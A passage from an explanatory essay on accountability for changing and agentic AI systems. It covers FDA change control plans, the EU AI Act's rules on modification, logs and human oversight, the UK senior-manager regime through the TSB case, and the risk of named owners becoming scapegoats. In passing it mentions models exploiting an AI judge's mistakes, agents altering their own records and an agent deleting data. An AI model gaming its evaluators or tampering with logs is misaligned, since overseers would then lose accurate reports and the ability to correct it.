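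Weinstock has been studying the rules on animals in the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217. One rule, where it applied, required people who kept dogs in the royal forests to cut three claws from the forefoot so that the dogs could not chase the king's deer. Anyone who had not done so paid three shillings. A similar precaution for the hotelier would have been a payment card that could not be used to rent servers.

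## Medical software that changes after approval

Unlike the dental clinic, which never agreed to have the agent on its computer, a hospital chooses its diagnostic software, usually after a regulator has reviewed it. But the version its doctors use a year later may differ from the one the regulator reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But AI devices often change, because manufacturers can improve a model by retraining it on data from new patients.

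A locked model stays the same while doctors use it. Its manufacturer may retrain it, perhaps twice a year, and test each new version before releasing it. A model that learns continuously changes by itself as it processes patients' data, so two hospitals that installed the same program in January may be running different versions by March. It may be that nobody tested the version that made a particular diagnosis, the same problem Matthias saw in the learning elevator.

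Keeping a model locked has risks too. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out that a static model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Requiring a full application for every update would discourage manufacturers from updating an aging model.

### The American change control plan

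The FDA now reviews some changes before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

Congress supplied the legal basis in December 2022 with a section of the device law, *§ 360e–4* on govinfo. It requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it. Many devices reach the market because they resemble one already on sale. The section requires the manufacturer of a new device to compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, which prevents a chain of approvals based on versions the agency never saw.

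The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) sets out what a plan should contain. The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each specific change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the version. It may repeat the test only if the cause was unrelated to the plan. Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and covers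 the changes' interactions and cumulative effect.

No plan covers changes to what the device is for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor and discovers that it can now predict a crisis. The manufacturer cannot add that claim without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain a ventilator program, but the manufacturer judges the results against a different standard from the one it had specified, so it also needs a new application.

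The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan generally makes its device illegal to sell. The agency can then seize the device or seek an injunction. The FDA will also consider plans for software that learns continuously, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software may change itself.

### An eye-disease detector with a floor

Suppose a program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. When the FDA authorizes it, it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease (90 percent sensitivity) and clears 85 of every 100 who don't (85 percent specificity). The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays above 87 percent.

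The manufacturer tests each version on 1,000 new patients with the disease. A version might do well by luck, so the plan requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to be above the floor. For a measured sensitivity *s* and *n* patients, the lower end is approximately

*s* − 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

| Version | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
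| A | 905 of 1,000 | 90.5% | 88.7% | Release |
| B | 885 of 1,000 | 88.5% | 86.5% | Record the failure, do not release |
| C | 895 of 1,000 | 89.5% | 87.6% | Release |

Version B scored above the floor but failed because its true sensitivity could be as low as 86.5 percent. The same score on 4,000 patients would have passed, so the manufacturer has a reason to plan a large test. But it can't be allowed to repeat the test until the version passes, because a version whose true sensitivity was exactly 87 percent would have about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test but about a 22 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

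The minimum acceptable performance also has to stay fixed. If the plan let each version be three percentage points worse than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 75 percent without violating the plan. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version.

Even a version that passes can leave some patients worse off. Suppose clinics screen 100,000 people a year, of whom 10,000 have the disease, and version C raises specificity to 91 percent. False alarms fall from 13,500 to 8,100, but the program misses 1,050 people with the disease instead of 1,000. The FDA accepted such trade-offs in advance when it authorized the plan.

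A single floor can hide a worse problem, a drop in sensitivity for one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test patients also have cataracts. The original program flagged 90 of them and 810 of the other 900. Version A flags 70 of them and 835 of the others. Overall sensitivity has risen to 90.5 percent, so the manufacturer can release a version that misses three in ten people with cataracts. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will test high-risk groups, and a careful plan would give each group its own floor. That requires many more test patients, since a result from 100 people is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

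Manufacturers already use such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets, and its developers had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

Every such test depends on who decides which answers are right. In the eye example, specialists would decide, but developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA has set no standard for how accurate such a judge must be, and proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any update an AI judge selects. The proposal seems right, because a model trained to score well with a judge may learn to exploit the judge's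 mistakes. The evidence that medical models exploit judges this way comes mainly from preprints.

### Who answers for a permitted change

Suppose version A misses the disease in a woman with cataracts, and she loses her sight. The FDA authorized the plan, the manufacturer chose the data and released the version, and a doctor relied on the result. The 2022 law does not cover compensation. The FDA expects the manufacturer to monitor the device's safety and performance after each update, but the manufacturer owes that duty to the regulator, and it does not provide compensation for her.

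Her chances of suing the manufacturer depend on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let a patient sue over a device that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an existing one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most claims under state law over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Nearly all radiology AI devices took the easier route, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. If the eye program did too, she can argue that a careful manufacturer would have tested it separately on patients with cataracts. The manufacturer can cite its compliance with the plan as evidence of care, but it can't claim that the FDA found version A safe, because the agency never examined that version.

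For a device that passed the stricter review, a manufacturer that followed its plan would have a good argument for protection. One that broke the plan would be more exposed to lawsuits, because *Riegel* allows claims based on violations of the FDA's own requirements.

The doctor had no control over the update and may not have known about it. If the hospital blames the doctor for trusting a program that had worked well for two years, the doctor becomes a moral crumple zone. The doctor would have much less excuse if the manufacturer had told them about the poorer results with cataracts.

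### How many devices have plans

Studies differ on how many AI devices have predetermined change control plans, but in all those cited here, most devices have none. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among the 168 devices it counted for 2024, or 16.7 percent, and the radiology review found 22 in its field for 2025 alone. Those 28 and 22 plans total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found for all three years, so the studies must have identified devices or plans differently. The radiology reviewers had to resolve contradictions between the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices in 9 of 34 cases. More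 recently, the consultancy Innolitics, in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), counted 12 plans among 86 devices.

Public reporting of the plans is uneven. Dabek's study, as described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), found that 90 percent of the plans publicly listed the intended changes, but only 72 percent reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70 percent relied at least partly on changes to the labeling or instructions. Only 30 percent included direct correspondence, so a doctor who doesn't reread the manual could easily miss an update.

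The radiology reviewers gave the public documents an average score of 5 out of 8 for completeness. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how far accuracy would have to fall to trigger retraining. The full plans may include these details, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from the public, but hospitals can't use the public summaries to compare products on either point. None of these studies measured whether patients fared better with devices that had plans.

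### What Europe treats as a new system

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses a similar approach. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must show in a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most medical AI, an independent organization called a notified body takes part. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified at the outset do not count as substantial modifications.

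If the eye program's maker had described its retraining and its floor in the original assessment, it could release version A in Europe without a new assessment. A version for detecting glaucoma would need a new assessment because it would have a different purpose.

But the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider could write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and hope it covers nearly any change, whereas the FDA would want a number. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June.

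These duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Under Europe's existing device rules, an update may require a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues write that manufacturers often sell static models to avoid the expense. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change control plans to those rules. Freyer and colleagues support the idea but point out that a plan can include only changes that somebody anticipated, so it does not suit a model meant to learn without a fixed limit.

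A hospital can become the provider itself if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A hospital that retrained the eye program on its own patients, in a way the manufacturer had not planned, would probably take over the provider's duties under the Act. The original provider would no longer have those duties for that system, but would generally have to cooperate with the hospital. This makes whoever controlled the change responsible, though a hospital may not realize that a few hours of work by its data team can give it the responsibilities of a manufacturer.

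Compensation falls under separate rules. A new EU directive on product liability makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by software updates under their control. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

Neither the plans nor the Act deals well with systems that depend on one another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another, from a different company, uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first company updates its program under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives scores that mean something slightly different from those its maker tested it on, so it may warn nurses too late. Each company followed its own rules, and only the hospital could have tested the two programs together. The FDA asks manufacturers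 whether a device needs testing alongside the equipment it exchanges data with, but a manufacturer can't test every combination a hospital might assemble.

### When the supplier changes the model

Most businesses that use AI have no change control plan. Suppose a retailer's board approves a tool that summarizes job applications. In March, the supplier replaces the tool's language model with a newer one. The new summaries are better, and each ends with a score from 1 to 10. By June, the recruiters are interviewing only applicants who scored at least 7. The company's risk register still correctly lists the tool's name, supplier and approval date, but the board never authorized a tool that determines who gets an interview.

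The legal position is also unclear. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so someone may now owe a provider's duties. The supplier might say that it sells summaries, and the retailer that it never changed the software. Schnurr expects more such problems as general-purpose assistants become agents, because the Act relies on a person having chosen a high-risk purpose, and an agent may start ranking applicants while pursuing another goal.

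In July 2026, Eva Erpenbach proposed in *Board Oversight of AI* that boards check for such changes through "functional continuity review". Someone would periodically confirm that a system still influences the same decision, with the same risk and under the same duty, as when the board approved it. A major model update, a change of supplier or a connection to new software could reopen the approval. Each review would record what the system now does and who relies on it. A reviewer at the retailer would probably discover the problem in ten minutes by asking the recruiters how they chose people to interview.

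Erpenbach doesn't estimate how much staff time the reviews would take. If a company has 40 AI tools, each updated monthly, and spends ten hours reviewing every update, the reviews take 4,800 hours a year, the work of about three full-time employees. Reviewing only the five tools that affect people's jobs, pay or health, six times a year each, would take 300 hours. The smaller program seems manageable for a large company, and the board would need to see only the cases where a tool's role had changed.

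The company would also need to know about updates for the review to work, so its contract should oblige the supplier to announce them and keep the old version available for a while. The company could then set a limit in advance, as in the FDA's method. For example, the retailer might run the same 200 old applications through both versions and postpone the switch if more than ten applicants moved on or off the shortlist. But this would test only the model. If recruiters used to interview one in five of the people the tool ranked low and now interview one in a hundred, the tool may be making the decision even if the supplier has changed nothing. Erpenbach's review could catch this, but a change control plan probably would not.

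There is no evidence yet that the review works. Erpenbach describes no company that has tried it, and nobody appears to have published a test. A review that finds nothing wrong 29 times out of 30 could become a formality, much as the permission requests did for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. A company could measure this in the same way, by quietly changing one tool's role in a trial and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

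## Naming a manager who answers: the British finance regime

If the retailer with the hiring tool had been a British bank, its regulators would already have held a document naming the executive responsible for that part of the business. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires this document. Britain introduced the regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that top bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind committees. According to the Bank of England, the regime is meant to increase individual accountability.

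### What a regulator has to prove

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers. A regulator must approve a person before a firm can put them in a top job. The firm must also submit a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person will answer for. Banks keep a map of how the statements fit together, so a gap should be visible before anything goes wrong. The firm itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as mortgage advisers, are fit for their jobs.

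A regulator can hold a senior manager liable for a firm's breach only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this plan in 2016. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules.

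In both cases, the regulator does not have to prove that the manager knew of the breach, so it avoids the difficulty LASST faces in proving what OpenAI knew. A manager who didn't know has to explain why no arrangement existed to tell them.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. It decided to move to a version of Sabadell's system that SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would build and run. TSB hired Carlos Abarca, the former chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm, as its chief information officer.

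According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also in charge of the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

TSB switched from the Lloyds system to a new one on the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and branches had trouble too. Going back was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December 10 to resolve it.

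The PRA's case against Abarca was about what he had done to check that SABIS was ready. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. Some services, including cash machines and the mobile app, had moved to the new system early and run into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that recovery from these incidents had sometimes been too slow, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

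On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of the four suppliers it considered critical had not yet confirmed its readiness. That confirmation arrived on April 10, but most of the four confirmations came with caveats about outstanding work. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined them critically, and he never asked for an updated letter. On April 17 he told the board that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration, but not the letter.

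The PRA found that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It set the fine at £116,600, or 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it by 30 percent to £81,620 because he settled. The reduced fine equals about five and a half weeks of his gross pay. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

The PRA held Abarca responsible for inadequate supervision, which it said had contributed to the disruption, although the direct causes were problems with configuration, capacity and coding. Because he settled, no tribunal tested that conclusion. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date of November 2017. But he was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, since he chaired the committee overseeing delivery and could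 have refused to vouch for SABIS.

### An agent that freezes the wrong accounts

Suppose a bank with two million customers, each with one account, buys an AI agent to find and freeze accounts that criminals are using. Nobody approves each freeze, because stolen money can leave an account within minutes. The bank's chief operating officer is the senior manager responsible for the agent, which runs on a model from an outside supplier.

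Criminals use 2,000 of the accounts each month, and the agent freezes 1,800 of them. It also freezes about 2,000 accounts belonging to honest customers, or one in every thousand, so more than half of the people it locks out are innocent. The officer can predict roughly how many honest customers will be locked out, though not which ones, and she has a good deal of control over how long they wait. If the bank takes five days to release an account, these customers lose about 10,000 days of access a month. Halving the agent's errors would cut that to 5,000 days, but releasing accounts within four hours would cut it to about 330, so having enough staff to answer the phone may be a more important reasonable step than improving the model.

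Now suppose the supplier updates the model overnight, and the agent starts freezing one in every 200 honest customers' accounts. Wrongful freezes rise from about 67 a day to 333, and total freezes from about 127 to 393. If the bank had limited the agent to 250 freezes a day, with any further cases passed to people, the limit would stop the agent on the first day. If the bank instead waited ten days for complaints to build up, it would lock out more than 3,300 innocent customers. The limit would also slow the bank's response to a real fraud attack, because people would have to handle the excess cases.

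To penalize the officer, a regulator would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, not merely that the agent made mistakes. A wrongful freeze is not always a breach, since money laundering law sometimes requires a bank to delay a transaction on suspicion and can bar it from telling the customer why. But the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a bank that ignored a threefold increase in freezes for ten days would probably violate it.

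The regulator would then look at what the officer had done. The TSB case suggests what it might expect of her.

| What happened at TSB | Reasonable step for the freezing agent |
|---|---|
| Abarca relied on the supplier's letter | Test the model on the bank's own past cases and look at the results |
| TSB did not formally reassess SABIS after early problems | Test again after every update and after any jump in wrongful freezes |
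| TSB could not see enough of the risk from 85 further suppliers | Find out whose model the agent uses and require notice of changes |
| The bank could not go back to the old system | Keep a way to stop the agent and release accounts in bulk |

The officer could not just blame the supplier, because the Prudential Regulation Authority holds that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities." But a large AI company might refuse to give one bank notice of its updates, in which case she could limit the agent's power, for example by letting it delay large payments for an hour but not freeze whole accounts. If the board overruled her and insisted that the agent be able to freeze whole accounts, a record of her advice would be a good defense, and the regulator would have reason to question the chief executive.

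A bank's statements could also divide responsibility badly. TSB split responsibility for outsourcing between Abarca and another senior manager. If a bank made one executive responsible for the agent and another for complaints, the executive who saw the warnings could not turn the agent off. OpenAI had this problem before the Hugging Face breach.

### What Parliament and the FCA said in 2026

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20, criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for doing too little about the risks of AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the committee found AI in wide use, particularly among insurers and international banks, although Britain has no AI-specific rules for finance. The committee wanted regulators to drop their "wait and see" approach and run stress tests for market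 shocks that automated systems might trigger, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the guidance should cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and "the accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers" when AI causes harm. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FCA has argued that its existing rules are flexible enough. Linklaters gives the Consumer Duty as an example of a rule that could push firms to be open about their use of AI.

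The FCA is right that the existing rules can reach the freezing agent. The PRA fined Abarca without a special rule about migrations, and a regulator could likewise ask what the operating officer had checked without a special rule about AI. But flexible rules don't specify how much checking is enough. Suppose she tests the updated model on 200 honest customers. If it wrongly freezes one account in 200 on average, it still has about a 37 percent chance of freezing none of them. On 20,000 honest customers, she would expect about 100 wrongful freezes from the updated model and 20 from the old one, a difference that would be hard to miss. Guidance on the size of such tests would help careful managers and make it easier to prove a case against careless ones. But managers might run the required test and stop thinking about risks it doesn't measure.

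Guidance for managers would not give them more influence over suppliers. A separate regime lets British regulators supervise outside companies that are critical to the financial system, once the Treasury has designated them. Regulators could then ask a supplier for information that a single bank's operating officer could not obtain. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the committee complained about the lack of progress in designating a major cloud and AI provider.

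### Roles in Singapore and companies in Washington

Singapore has taken a broader but weaker approach. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at Davos in January, as announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance for any organization that deploys agents, whether or not it is in finance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how such an organization might divide the work:

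- Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach.
- Product teams design and test the agents, and monitor them in use.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the organization's policies and report problems.

The framework identifies suppliers of models, agent platforms and tools as parties outside the organization, and advises deployers to settle by contract who is responsible for matters such as security and performance. If a supplier's product doesn't offer enough control, the deployer should consider an alternative or restrict what the agent does. People should approve irreversible actions, and the organization should regularly audit whether these approvals still work as a safeguard.

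Singapore updated its agentic AI governance framework on May 20, expanding the guidance on human accountability after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) says the update includes new practices and case studies on third-party agents and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

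The framework focuses more than the British regime does on the engineers and suppliers who shape an agent. In the freezing case, it would make the product team responsible for noticing the jump. But it sets no penalty if the team misses it, and it doesn't require any single executive to account for how leaders, engineers and the supplier worked together. The two approaches would work well together, since dividing the work among several teams is one of the reasonable steps a named manager could take.

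The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments that place duties on companies. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An outside auditor may find what an internal team has missed or would prefer not to report, and the British regime does not guarantee such a check. But the commitments do not name an executive who must answer for a bad audit.

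The Hugging Face breach shows why naming a responsible manager might matter. Under a regime like Britain's, a regulator could have asked one senior manager at OpenAI what steps they had taken to ensure the warnings of May and June reached whoever approved the July restart. The manager could not have answered simply that the people in charge didn't know about the warnings.

### When the named owner is a scapegoat

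Companies outside finance are also being advised to name an owner for each agent. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 21 of the 29 who responded agreed. Panelist Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction" that allows blame laundering. The article presenting the results recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and keeping responsibility shared among developers, deployers and the people who set the agent's task.

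SmarterArticles objects that naming an owner is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, so companies may stop once they have a name. The owner could then be an employee who approved a system they did not design and had little power to stop. The panel's vote does not answer this objection, because companies could avoid blaming the agent, as most of these experts want, and still blame the wrong person.

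Some employees already answer for decisions they cannot change. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could overrule their diagnostic software and expected to answer for the result. The five bank employees worked with software that approved or refused loans, and their job was to explain its decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One said that customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two friends in very similar situations apply. Only one was approved, and the employee could do nothing but apologize to the other.

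Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the software had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. Workers in the management group could depart from the software's recommendation, but following it required little explanation. One recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending."

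The study had sixteen participants, recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, so it can't show how common this is. It also used a broad definition of AI that included rule-based software, so it is not specifically about agents. But it describes the mechanism clearly, and a larger project found something similar. According to SmarterArticles, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić reported in *Harvard Business Review* in July that workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology had to defend AI decisions they had not made. Having to justify a decision also tended to make workers go along with the AI, unless they kept learning from their conversations with the people affected.

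The problem may get worse when an agent's work passes through several steps. SmarterArticles describes a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* that calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility drains away from one step to the next. At the bank, for example, one model might rate a payment as 60 percent likely to be fraud. A second might summarize the case as "suspected fraud", and the tool that freezes the account might record only "fraud". The branch employee who meets the customer sees a firm conclusion and doesn't know that the first model put the likelihood at only 60 percent. The word "drains" goes too far if it means that nobody is responsible any longer. Whoever chose to connect the steps without passing on the uncertainty is just as responsible, even though the branch employee can't see what was left out.

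Defenders of named responsibility reply that personal exposure makes managers demand real control. Before accepting responsibility for an agent, an operating officer who could lose money and her chance of approval for another senior job has a reason to insist on notice of updates and a way to switch the agent off. She is also senior enough to make these demands and to refuse responsibility if they are not met, unlike a bank teller with the title of "agent owner".

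The TSB case gives this reply some support. Abarca helped to postpone the migration when the bank was not ready, as a manager who must answer for the outcome should, though he may have had other reasons. But six months later, his personal responsibility did not lead him to question the letter from SABIS. Signing can easily become a formality, even for people whose names are on file with a regulator. The other executives also had to attest that their departments were ready, and all the attestations were identical except for an additional paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's.

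The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. If a manager thought that only one serious failure in ten would lead to a fine of five and a half weeks' pay, the expected cost of a failure would be about half a week's pay. Damage to a career is probably a stronger deterrent, and a long investigation can do some of that damage even without a fine. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

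The British regime also guards against scapegoating, but other companies can easily lose this protection when they copy the idea. The regulator must prove that the manager failed to take steps that were reasonable in that position, so a manager who had no power over the system has a defense. A company outside any such regime that names a junior employee as an agent's owner may blame or demote that employee without proving this. If it wants the benefits of a named owner, it should choose someone who receives the warnings and can stop the agent without asking permission, and it should consider what that person could have done before assigning blame. The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed would need less, such as reasons they could give a customer and a way to send a case back for review.

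## Europe's rules on records and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requirements for systems it classes as high-risk include automatic records of what the system did and people who can overrule it. The Act does not make companies name an executive who answers for each AI system, as British regulators do for banks. High-risk systems include software for choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, and some parts of regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would usually fall outside this category. The people overseeing a high-risk system are supposed to direct its decisions, but a company can keep the records without this happening, because storing an approver's name is much easier than making sure the approver decided anything.

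### What the four articles require

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified each match. Logs of hiring or lending decisions don't have to name the person who approved them, though a careful company would include the name.

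The provider of a system and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. Six months may be too short to uncover discrimination. If a pattern takes a year of decisions to detect, a company that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted half the evidence by then.

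The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

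For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. So the provider has to build a way to override the system, and the deployer has to assign someone who is able and allowed to use it. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a share of errors that an overseer must catch.

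None of these duties applies yet. For recruitment, credit assessment and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they would have applied from August 2, 2026, as the National Law Review explains. In July the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reason that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, sets these dates:

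| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if the design stays the same |

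A retailer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet these duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and the delay does not affect those investigations because the rules on general-purpose models already apply.

### What a complete log can prove

Suppose a bank uses AI software to recommend whether to grant small loans, and one reviewer makes the final decision on 600 applications in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the reviewer has 48 seconds for each. The log records the time, the software version, the applicant's data, the recommendation, and the reviewer's name and response, which is more than the Act requires.

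Such a log lets an investigator establish that version 12 recommended a refusal at 10:14:05 and that someone using the reviewer's account accepted it at 10:14:53. If the bank later discovers that version 12 misread the income of self-employed people, it can use the log to find everyone affected and reconsider their applications. Both uses depend on nobody having altered the log, and OpenAI's agents altered some of their records. The name in the log also identifies only an account. At PocketOS, a log could have traced the deletion to Crane's token, although Crane had not ordered it.

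Now suppose the log for one day contains 594 accepted recommendations and six overrides. Two very different situations could produce it:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors the reviewer catches | Logged acceptances | Logged overrides | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, excellent reviewer | 6 | 6 | 594 | 6 | 0 |
| Poor software, hurried reviewer | 30 | 6 | 594 | 6 | 24 |

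The table assumes that the reviewer never overrides a correct recommendation. In the second case, about 6,000 mistakes would reach customers in a year of 250 working days. The log would record a name and a time for each mistake, but nothing in it would show whether the reviewer understood the applications.

Timestamps can disprove a careful review more easily than they can prove one. If checking an application properly takes six minutes, a log showing 48 seconds is evidence against the bank. Checking all 600 properly would take 60 hours, a day's work for seven and a half reviewers. But a six-minute gap between clicks would show only that the reviewer had time to check the application, since they might have spent those minutes on the phone.

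The log also doesn't show whether the reviewer was free to choose differently. Suppose each override requires a written explanation that takes five minutes, while accepting takes one click. Overriding all 30 wrong recommendations would take two and a half hours and leave less than 35 seconds for each of the other 570 applications. A reviewer with a daily target of 600 would feel pressure to accept, and the log would not include the target. Blaming the reviewer for the 24 mistakes would create a moral crumple zone, since whoever set the target had far more control.

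The bank could learn much more by secretly adding 20 applications with known errors to the 3,000 that the reviewer handles each week. The hurried reviewer would catch about four, and the excellent one nearly all. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

This works only where the bank knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Someone reviewing job applicants must consider discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and cannot simply adopt the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Where people disagree about the correct outcome, it is hard to show that the software swayed the reviewer.

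### Whether overseers correct the system

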